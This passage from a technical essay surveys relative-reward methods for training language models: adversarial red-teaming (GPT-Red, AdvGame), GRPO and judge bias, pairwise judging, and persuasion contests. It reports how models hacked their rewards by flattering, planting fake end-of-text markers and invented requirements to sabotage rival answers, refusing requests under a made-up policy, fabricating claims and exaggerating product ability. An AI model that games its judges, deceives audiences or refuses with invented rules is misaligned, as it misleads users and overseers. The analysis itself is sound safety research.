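GPT-Red mainly practises prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for recent production models. Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios reused from a public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on categories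 of attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, so its robustness only partly carried over to new categories.

Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, early and late. This is some evidence against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in debate, where players forget how to beat strategies they no longer face.

### The case against exact opposition

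An attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly can win without finding dangerous failures. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that it can provoke gibberish instead. Gibberish neither answers a request helpfully nor declines a harmful one well, so the defender scores badly. Provoking gibberish is too easy for the attacker, and it teaches the defender little about resisting real attacks.

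Their system, AdvGame, changes the attacker's goal. It rewards the defender for complying with harmless prompts and for deflecting harmful ones, which means offering safe information on a related subject. It rewards the attacker for getting the defender to do the opposite, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. The table gives simplified scores for a harmful prompt.

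| Response | Defender | Attacker under exact opposition | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker gains as much by provoking gibberish as by obtaining harmful information. In AdvGame, gibberish earns the attacker no more than a failed attack.

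How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on its judge, which labels responses as harmful or as refusals but does not grade their quality. The judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the defender replied to a harmful prompt with gibberish, the attacker would lose 1 point under the earlier payoffs, compared with losing 3 for a refusal and gaining 3 for a harmful response. If the defender replied to a harmless prompt with gibberish, the defender would get the maximum score.

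Bullwinkel and colleagues score attacks on harmful prompts so that the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. A response must be on topic to count as a successful attack, so the defender can gain by giving useless replies such as gibberish. To prevent one such evasion, they give the defender a score of zero if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin.

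OpenAI's rewards are also asymmetric in most settings. In prompt injection, GPT-Red is rewarded only if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the attack and finishing its original task. If the defender produces nonsense, neither side succeeds. The original task serves the same purpose as harmless prompts, because a defender that refuses to do anything will fail it.

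An attacker can still exploit the judge after its reward is changed, as critics do in debate training. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often sent ambiguous requests for which the grading program would mark a reasonable response as a failure. GPT-Red also gets no reward for invalid attacks, including some that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to rework it.

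### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared the two systems on Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested an intermediate version, AdvGame-GRPO, which has AdvGame's attacker reward and separate networks but, like Self-RedTeam, uses numerical scores. The first three rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-GRPO | Full AdvGame |
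|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Instruction-following score | 29.4 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chat quality score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 |

Full AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam and at least as useful on these two measures. It answered slightly fewer disguised harmless prompts, 94.4% compared with 98.4%.

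Most of the improvement seems to come from the training method, though. In the full version, the judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, and a running average of recent versions of each model generates the practice material. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5% without the running average, and to 30.8% when responses were scored separately. Freezing the attacker raised it only to 16.6%. Comparing AdvGame-GRPO with Self-RedTeam comes closest to isolating the effect of the changed game. AdvGame-GRPO did clearly better on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on HarmBench. The two methods differ in both the attacker's reward and whether the models share weights, so the comparison does not show how much harm the incentive to provoke gibberish was doing.

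The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less one-sided. AdvGame's model scored 41.0 for chat quality against 13.6 for Self-RedTeam's, but was more vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" prompts, at 42.0% against 32.3%. Both models refused over a quarter of disguised harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues had to train this Self-RedTeam model from the published code. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% compliance on disguised harmless prompts for their own version, so part of the difference may come from how each team trained the model.

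AdvGame's reward also includes a penalty for departing from the original model. In equilibrium, the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

original probability of y × e^(reward of y / β)

where β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. If a harmful response scores 1 point less than a safe one, its odds against the safe one are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times lower than in the original model. The penalty keeps the text readable, but it means that even in equilibrium harmful responses are rare and not impossible.

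### One network or two

Self-RedTeam and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) use a single set of weights for both the attacker and the defender. This saves memory, and the opposite rewards do not cancel as long as training credits each role separately. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise each role's rewards separately.

Wen and colleagues object that training the two roles still pushes the same weights in conflicting directions, since an update that makes the network better at writing attacks may make it worse at refusing them. Paulus and colleagues add that the network may learn to refuse to write attacks, which would end the contest, and that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues' shared models did become safer on the benchmarks, which is evidence against a strong form of this last claim. But those benchmarks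 measure responses to harmful requests, and a user might still be able to get the model to write attacks by imitating the attacker's instructions.

When the attacker and defender are separate networks, developers can prepare the attacker without affecting the model they intend to release. Llama 3.1 refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version without its safety training as the attacker. Wen and colleagues first taught their attacker 20 rewriting strategies from worked examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their attacker alone, because an unprepared attacker lost so often that the defender had little to learn from. When they used a larger attacker, the defender became safer but answered only 88.8% of disguised harmless prompts, down from 95.6%.

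On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of one set of disguised prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 25.5%. Wen and colleagues judged the responses in this test with the same model that supplied MAGIC's rewards, which may have favoured their system. With GPT-4o as the judge and an adaptive attacker, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 25.3% for MAGIC and 31.9% for Self-RedTeam. The systems also differ in how they prepare and train the attacker, so neither comparison isolates the effect of separate weights. A fair test would hold the judge, the rewards and the attacker's preparation fixed and change only the number of networks.

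La Malfa and colleagues freeze one network and train a small add-on for each role, so learning to attack cannot change the defender's add-on or the shared network. Both roles improved on the three models they tested, and the method uses much less memory than two full networks.

### A partner instead of an opponent

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, pursue the same goals through cooperation. In their system, WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts a response and a feedback agent suggests how to improve it. The conversation agent receives 1 for a response that is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is

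score after the feedback − score before it

The feedback agent gains 1 if the draft needlessly refuses a harmless question and the revision answers it safely, and loses 1 if its advice spoils a good draft. This reward is also a difference between two scores, but both scores belong to the same partner. On an easy prompt, the draft and the revision score the same, so the feedback agent gets no credit.

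The feedback agent could get more reward if drafts were worse, because it would have more to fix. But training rewards the conversation agent for good first drafts as well as good revisions, so it has no incentive to make its drafts worse. The feedback agent must also identify whether each draft is unsafe or a needless refusal, and it is rewarded for an improvement only if the judge agrees with this diagnosis. Without that condition, the reward for improvement dominated training and the diagnoses became less accurate.

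WaltzRL reduced unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%, and needless refusals on another benchmark from 45.3% to 9.9%. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame release only the defender, but WaltzRL uses both agents after training, so an attack has to get past both. The feedback agent steps in only when it finds a fault, which limits the extra computation.

Cooperation removes the incentive to provoke gibberish, because a useless response earns neither agent a reward. But both agents can gain if the judge mistakes a harmful response for a safe one. WaltzRL also draws its prompts from an existing collection, so neither agent has an incentive to search for attacks outside it.

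## Ranking a model's answers against each other

Most relative rewards in language-model training need only one role, rather than separate attackers and defenders. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm rewards each answer by comparing it with the others. This makes learning steadier, but it does not correct the judge's mistake when an answer fools it, and some ways of comparing answers make fooling the judge easier.

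### The group average

GRPO, the method that made some forecasters overconfident, does this with a group of n answers. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains, their rewards may come from a checking program, a language-model judge or a preference reward model, which gives each answer a single score. GRPO converts answer i's reward, rᵢ, into an advantage:

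Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The average includes the answer's own reward, but this changes only the scale, because

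rᵢ − r̄ = ((n − 1)/n) × (rᵢ − average of the other rewards)

With four answers, Dr. GRPO sets each answer's advantage to three quarters of the difference between its reward and the average reward of the other three. Hudson's joint rule uses the same difference without the factor of three quarters.

### Leniency and flattery

Suppose a model writes four answers, A to D, with true qualities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. A lenient judge adds 0.2 to every score, and 0.4 more to any answer that praises the user.

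| Situation | Scores of A, B, C and D | Average | Scores minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, −0.15 |
| Lenient judge | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, −0.15 |
| Lenient judge, D flatters | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.85 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Lenient judge, all flatter | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.0 | 1.15 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, −0.15 |
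| Lenient judge, all but C flatter | 1.1, 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05, 0.15, −0.15, −0.05 |

The leniency raises all four scores equally, so it cancels out. D's flattery raises only D's score, so D, the worst of the four answers, receives the largest reward, and training makes answers like it more common.

Once all four answers contain flattery, its effect cancels too, and the rewards are the same as under an accurate judge. Training favours the best answer again, but it keeps the flattery. Removing the flattery from C alone would lower C's reward from 0.15 to −0.15, even though C would still be the best answer.

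### Less noise, same goal

Leniency that raises every score equally gives a model no reason to prefer one answer to another, so subtracting the average removes no incentive in that case.

REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, shows what the subtraction does. It samples an answer y and moves the model's parameters in the direction

r(y) ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to y, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Averaged over many samples, this is the direction that most increases the expected reward. Subtracting a fixed amount b from every reward changes the average direction by b times

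Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The change is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. This remains true if b varies between groups, as long as b does not depend on the answer y. The average score of the other answers meets this condition because the model generated them independently of y.

Suppose a model flatters half the time, and a flattering answer scores 1.0 while a plain one scores 0.6. Raising the probability of flattery from 0 to 1 would raise the expected score by 0.4. The algorithm estimates this slope from each sampled answer as twice the answer's score if it flatters and minus twice its score if it does not.

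| Reward used | Estimate from a flattering answer | Estimate from a plain answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score from a judge who adds a further 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Score minus the average of 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average push towards flattery is the same in all three rows. Subtracting the average score brings the estimates closer together, so the model learns more efficiently, including when it learns to flatter.

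Hudson's joint rule removes a real incentive because one realised outcome determines both predictors' scores, so the amount subtracted from a predictor's reward depends on what that predictor did. In GRPO, the judge scores each answer separately. D's flattery does not raise the scores of A, B or C, so subtracting those scores does not reduce D's gain.

### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's other step, dividing by s, does change what the model learns. Suppose four answers are equally good, but one contains a phrase that leads the judge to score it 0.01 higher. The division raises that answer's advantage from 0.0075 to 1.73, and the result would still be 1.73 if the phrase added 0.5. When the answers are otherwise equal, a trivial bias influences training as much as a serious one.

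*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in image generation to it. Models that score images often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and the division magnifies the small gaps. In the paper's experiments, one scoring model pushed the generator towards oversaturated colours and another towards unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores kept rising.

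The division magnifies random errors as well. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how answers' scores bunch between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1 as a model improves. When a judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers in the group. Random errors slow learning but cancel out over many prompts, whereas the model can learn to satisfy a consistent preference for flattery or dark pictures.

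### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Both teams replaced separate scores with comparisons. Wang and colleagues had a model choose the better image in each pair, and rewarded each image with its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of rivals that i beats) / (n − 1)

This is a rank-based reward. In the example where only D flatters, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If there are no ties, the win rates always average one half, so the rewards are constant-sum.

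Win rates limit how much an exploit can raise an answer's reward. Flattery that adds 4 points to D's score gains D no more than flattery that adds 0.4, because 0.4 is already enough to beat every other answer. But win rates do not prevent a small bias from deciding the order. If the answers are equally good and the judge consistently scores a certain phrase higher, the answer containing it gets a win rate of 1, however small the difference in score. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report much less reward hacking with win rates, and a gain of 5.84 percentage points on their own benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

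Much therefore depends on whether judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them. Paulus and colleagues had the judge in AdvGame compare responses in pairs because they expected language models to pick the better of two responses more reliably than they could score each one. Their defender did become easier to attack when the judge scored responses separately.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite problem. They took answers that a judge had ranked below another answer and rewrote them to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but no better. The judge reversed its preference about 35% of the time when it compared the answers directly, but only about 9% when it scored them separately. For flattery alone, the figures were 34.9% and 9.7%.

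On pairs that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the four judges also declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, though they gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately. A judge that has to choose between two equal answers will tend to choose based on style. Separate scores avoid this partly because they are coarse, which also makes them miss the small but real differences that Zhang and colleagues wanted to reward. These experiments tested the judges but did not train any models on their verdicts.

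The order of the answers also affects comparisons. *J1* (2025) reports that even its best pairwise judge gave inconsistent verdicts in up to 20% of cases when the order changed. This is less dangerous than a bias towards flattery, since a model cannot control where its answer appears. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, and judging each pair in both orders removes much of it.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested pairwise judging in training. They showed the judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem and gave the solver a reward of 1 for the solution the judge chose and 0 for the other. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. They had thought pairwise judging might be harder to exploit, because seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one could stop the judge from accepting the wrong one. They concluded that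 it trained the solver more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, which included things other than correctness.

One likely reason is that the two solutions in a pair are often both right or both wrong. If a solver is right 75% of the time and its attempts succeed independently, this happens in 62.5% of pairs. It is even more common when attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, as they usually do. The judge still has to pick a winner in these pairs, so it must choose on some basis other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and measured results on the training problems, and the researchers did not study in detail what the solver had learned.

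### Preferences as a game

Many methods assume that a hidden score explains every preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer y beats answer y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′))

where R is the hidden score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so leniency cancels here too.

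Online direct preference optimisation, the method behind the full version of AdvGame, uses this model without calculating R. The language model writes two answers, a judge picks a winner w and a loser l, and training reduces

−log σ(β log [π(w) π₀(l) / (π₀(w) π(l))])

where π₀ is the original model and β controls how closely the trained model stays to it. The expression becomes smaller as the model favours w over l more strongly than the original did.

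Some preferences do not fit any hidden score. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash learning from human feedback, instead treats preferences as a constant-sum game between two policies (a policy is a model's way of choosing answers). It looks for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

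π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

In the example, this policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Self-play training moves the model toward this policy. In one version of the method, the opponent is a mixture of the current and original models. The running average of recent models in AdvGame is a practical approximation of that mixture.

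*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such preferences with GRPO. It compares answers on several dimensions and, for each dimension, averages each answer's preference scores against the rest of its group. With one dimension and a fixed weight, the method becomes ordinary GRPO with that average as the reward.

Solving the game does not correct a judge's bias toward flattery. If the judge prefers a flattering version of an answer to the plain one 80% of the time, a plain policy wins only 20% of its comparisons with a policy that gives the same answers with flattery added. Every policy then does better by flattering, so in equilibrium both players flatter and each wins half the time. Neither player can point out the other's flattery, as a critic in a debate could, because players in this game can only write answers.

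### Tournaments for open-ended tasks

Comparing every pair takes many verdicts, 28 for a group of eight answers, and each answer may be a long research report. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number with a knockout tournament. The model first writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The resulting scores determine the seeding, so that good answers do not eliminate each other early. A knockout then decides the final order, for a total of 14 comparisons. An answer's reward is

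r = 1 − rank/(n − 1)

where the best answer has rank 0, and the algorithm normalises these rewards as GRPO does. On a set of travel-planning tasks, this format did almost as well as comparing every pair, with average win rates of 32.5% and 32.9% against a fixed set of answers. An unseeded tournament that eliminated answers after two losses used the same number of comparisons and reached 30.2%.

In the main experiment, the tournament-trained model won 41.8% of travel-planning comparisons, against 16.4% for a model trained with GRPO on separate scores. On research tasks, it won 64.3% against 25.2%. It also completed 99% of the research tasks, against 17% for the GRPO model. But the tournament judge read the reasoning and tool use behind each answer, while the GRPO judge read only the final answer, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from ranking. The win rates also came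 from other language-model judges, which could share a weakness with the judge used in training.

*ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of tournament and the same reward formula, but then builds on the result to work out which steps of a long task deserve credit.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the information given to the judge more nearly equal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. In each round, a larger model picked winners from groups of two or four reports, and each winner got a point. The tournament could run up to eight times per prompt. The table gives scores on a public benchmark after two passes through the training data.

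| Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 |
| One overall score per report (GRPO) | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each criterion (GRPO) | 41.2 |
| Separate scores, normalised criterion by criterion | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 55.1 |

The best tournament was one of ten that Yang and colleagues tried, each in a single run. The ten scored between 46.0 and 55.1 and averaged 51.8, only about one point above the best alternatives. These results are stronger evidence that relative rewards work better than one overall score than that tournaments work better than simpler comparisons. Normalising the scores for each criterion separately worked as well as using win rates.

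The same model acted as judge in training and on the benchmark, so a trick that fooled this judge would also raise the benchmark score. Yang and colleagues accept that tournaments do not eliminate a judge's errors. They also point out that developers cannot tell from tournament rewards whether the model is improving, so they still need absolute scores or a fixed opponent.

### Winning at the rival's expense

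When a judge reads two answers together, one can affect its opinion of the other. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) unintentionally trained a small Llama model to exploit this. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, and used win rates from those judges to train the Llama model. One judge, which reasoned before deciding, matched the strong model's verdicts 94.8% of the time on a fixed set of answers.

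When trained with a judge that did not reason, the Llama model learned tricks that inflated its scores from that judge alone. The tricks it learned with the reasoning judge also inflated its scores from the strong model and from a third model, GPT-4.1, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

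Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, followed by repeated claims that the response was excellent. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answer itself happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's own requirements, so a rival that had answered the original request appeared to have failed. This sabotage works only because the judge reads both answers together. A judge that read each answer separately would still see the self-praise, but the added requirements couldn't make the rival look worse.

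Deception also arose without comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of model on separate scores, it learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that prohibited them and then praise its own refusal. That model scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Pairwise training therefore appears to have produced more widely effective tricks, but the two models had different judges, and the pairwise experiments were smaller because they took about six times as long to run.

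### Comparing with a fixed answer

The comparison need not be with the model's current answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each new answer with reference answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If a preference reward model gives the new answer a score of r and a reference answer a score of r₀, the reward is

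σ(r − r₀)

averaged over the reference answers if there are several. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer would beat the old one, so Fu and colleagues call the method Preference As Reward, or PAR.

The reward can never exceed 1, and it rises more and more slowly:

| Lead over the reference answer | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
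| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |

A model that has just started training gains a lot of reward by improving, but once it is 5 points ahead, another point adds almost nothing, whether that point comes from better work or flattery. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, several methods began to show reward hacking once the reward model's score passed about 6, so the curve is nearly flat where the score is least reliable.

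The PAR experiments used a small model, Gemma2-2B, and PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model, as judged by another language model.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
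| Logarithm of a similar curve | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Fu and colleagues picked the best versions using a separate set of prompts, so PAR's final version could beat the one picked as its best. PAR kept the model from getting worse, but did not make it better than it could otherwise have become.

The limit on the reward probably explains much of this. Simply capping the score at 5 also reduced reward hacking. Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 did too, but that protection failed when training continued for a second pass, while PAR's lasted. Clipping to a moving range did not help, perhaps because the range rises with the scores and so sets no fixed limit.

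But the same curve without a reference answer did much worse than PAR, so a limit is not enough by itself. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten. Raw scores can start anywhere on the curve, including where it is already flat. Subtracting the reference answer's score makes every prompt start near the steepest part.

Large rewards also made PPO's second network harder to train, so PAR may have helped partly by stabilising the algorithm. GRPO has no such network. It showed no reward hacking in this setting even without PAR, and adding PAR improved its results only slightly. PAR's success with PPO is therefore weaker evidence about how to prevent hacking in GRPO.

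Comparing against a fixed answer may also explain why PAR reduced hacking while DeepMind's pairwise judging sped it up. Both rewards have a maximum of 1, but a model that has learned to flatter soon wins almost every comparison with a fixed answer and has little left to gain. If it is compared with its own current answers, it wins only half the time however much it flatters, so it can always raise its reward by flattering a little more. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the judge and the algorithm the same and changing only whether the comparison answer comes from the starting model or the current one.

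When a model is scored against fixed reference answers, the reward levels off for honest improvement as well as for flattery. A developer could replace the reference answers with better ones as the model improves, but if the new answers already flatter, the model would again gain by flattering more. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear under any of these methods if training goes on long enough.

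## Models competing for buyers, voters and leaderboard places

AI systems also compete in public for customers, votes and leaderboard places. One system's gain is again another's loss, but the audience usually cannot check what it reads, and the losing system gets no reward for pointing out the winner's false claims.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

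GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. During training, both messages came from the same model. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to imitate it, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character had written about the two messages, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

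Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. In the table, a win rate of 50% is a tie. The last three columns show the percentage of messages that a grading model marked as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback | Marked before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
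|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1 | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3 | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4 | 53.0 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2 | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4 | 57.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8 | 52.4 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in posts. Across the two models and five measures, harm rose in nine of ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased after training even though the posts won more often.

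The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback. The election figures also mix runs, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Of the paper's best-known figures, only those for social media, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

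The percentage increases also start from low rates. Qwen's 188.6% increase was from about 17 marked posts to 49, out of 1,024. Llama's 14.0% increase was from about 23 marked pitches to 27. That change is too small to mean much, because three gradings of the untrained model gave counts between 18 and 26.

### What the grader counted

GPT-4o graded each message by reading it with its source and answering a fixed question. A message counted as "disinformation" if it contained any number or quantity that was not in the source. One post counted because it gave 80 deaths from a bombing when the article had reported at least 78. A correct figure from outside the source would also count, but an invented quotation would not. The misrepresentation question used language from US consumer law to ask whether a pitch promoted unfair or deceptive conduct. It did not ask directly whether the pitch contradicted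 the product description. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each measure by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for each of four measures, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

They also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as convincingly. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Training for approval therefore increases some kinds of deception with some audiences, but not all kinds with every audience.

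When 38 human participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans. The test doesn't show that false claims produced the gain, since the grader detected none in most of the winning pitches.

### Persuasion without a rival

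El and Zou blame competition, but they did not train a model to please an audience without comparing its messages with others. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, before a simulated juror who heard no defence. They rewarded the models for increasing the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 training steps.

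This kind of dishonesty therefore does not require a rival. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise found more deception after training bargaining agents to maximise their own gains, even though the reward did not favour deception. Rewarding a model for beating another model's message preserves the incentive to mislead the audience, as does ranking a model's own answers against each other.

It is less clear how much the falsehoods help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested real participants, found that 29.7% of checkable claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16.0% on average. The most persuasive models also made about four times as many checkable claims per conversation as average, so some of the inaccuracy may be a by-product of saying more. Telling a model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate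 without making it significantly more persuasive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for contracts lied more when they had explicit permission, but did not win more often.

If so, developers could remove much of the dishonesty without losing much persuasiveness. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of the two goals, honesty and persuasiveness, by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the original reward did not favour them over making things up.

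### Sellers who copy each other

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between AI products already on the market, with no further training. The researchers gave each of ten real Amazon data tools and ten real Instagram data tools a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's 300-character description every round. The sellers saw a sample of their own tool's output, all the rival descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. They were told only to get selected more often. Buyer agents then chose tools for 360 questions, using the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

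All five models that played the sellers came to exaggerate what their tools could do. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers still found capable tools. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked much the same. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% they would get by choosing at random.

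This contest is constant-sum because the sellers always share 360 choices. They cannot all gain by exaggerating, but a seller that stops while the others continue may lose its customers. Exaggeration cancelled much of the better tools' advantage, so buyers chose worse tools more often. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%, close to an equal share among ten. Tools that could answer almost nothing attracted no buyers at first but eventually won between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

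One extra sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned reduced the Gemini sellers' exaggeration to a mild level. But such instructions are not always enough. In the simulated market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), competing merchants told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%.

### How votes become ratings

Developers compete for a different kind of approval on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives every model a rating, R, chosen so that the predicted results fit the votes as closely as possible. On the usual scale,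 the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

The calculation assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample. A developer can break this assumption by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten identical copies of a model have a true rating of 1,200, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured ratings will average about 1,215.

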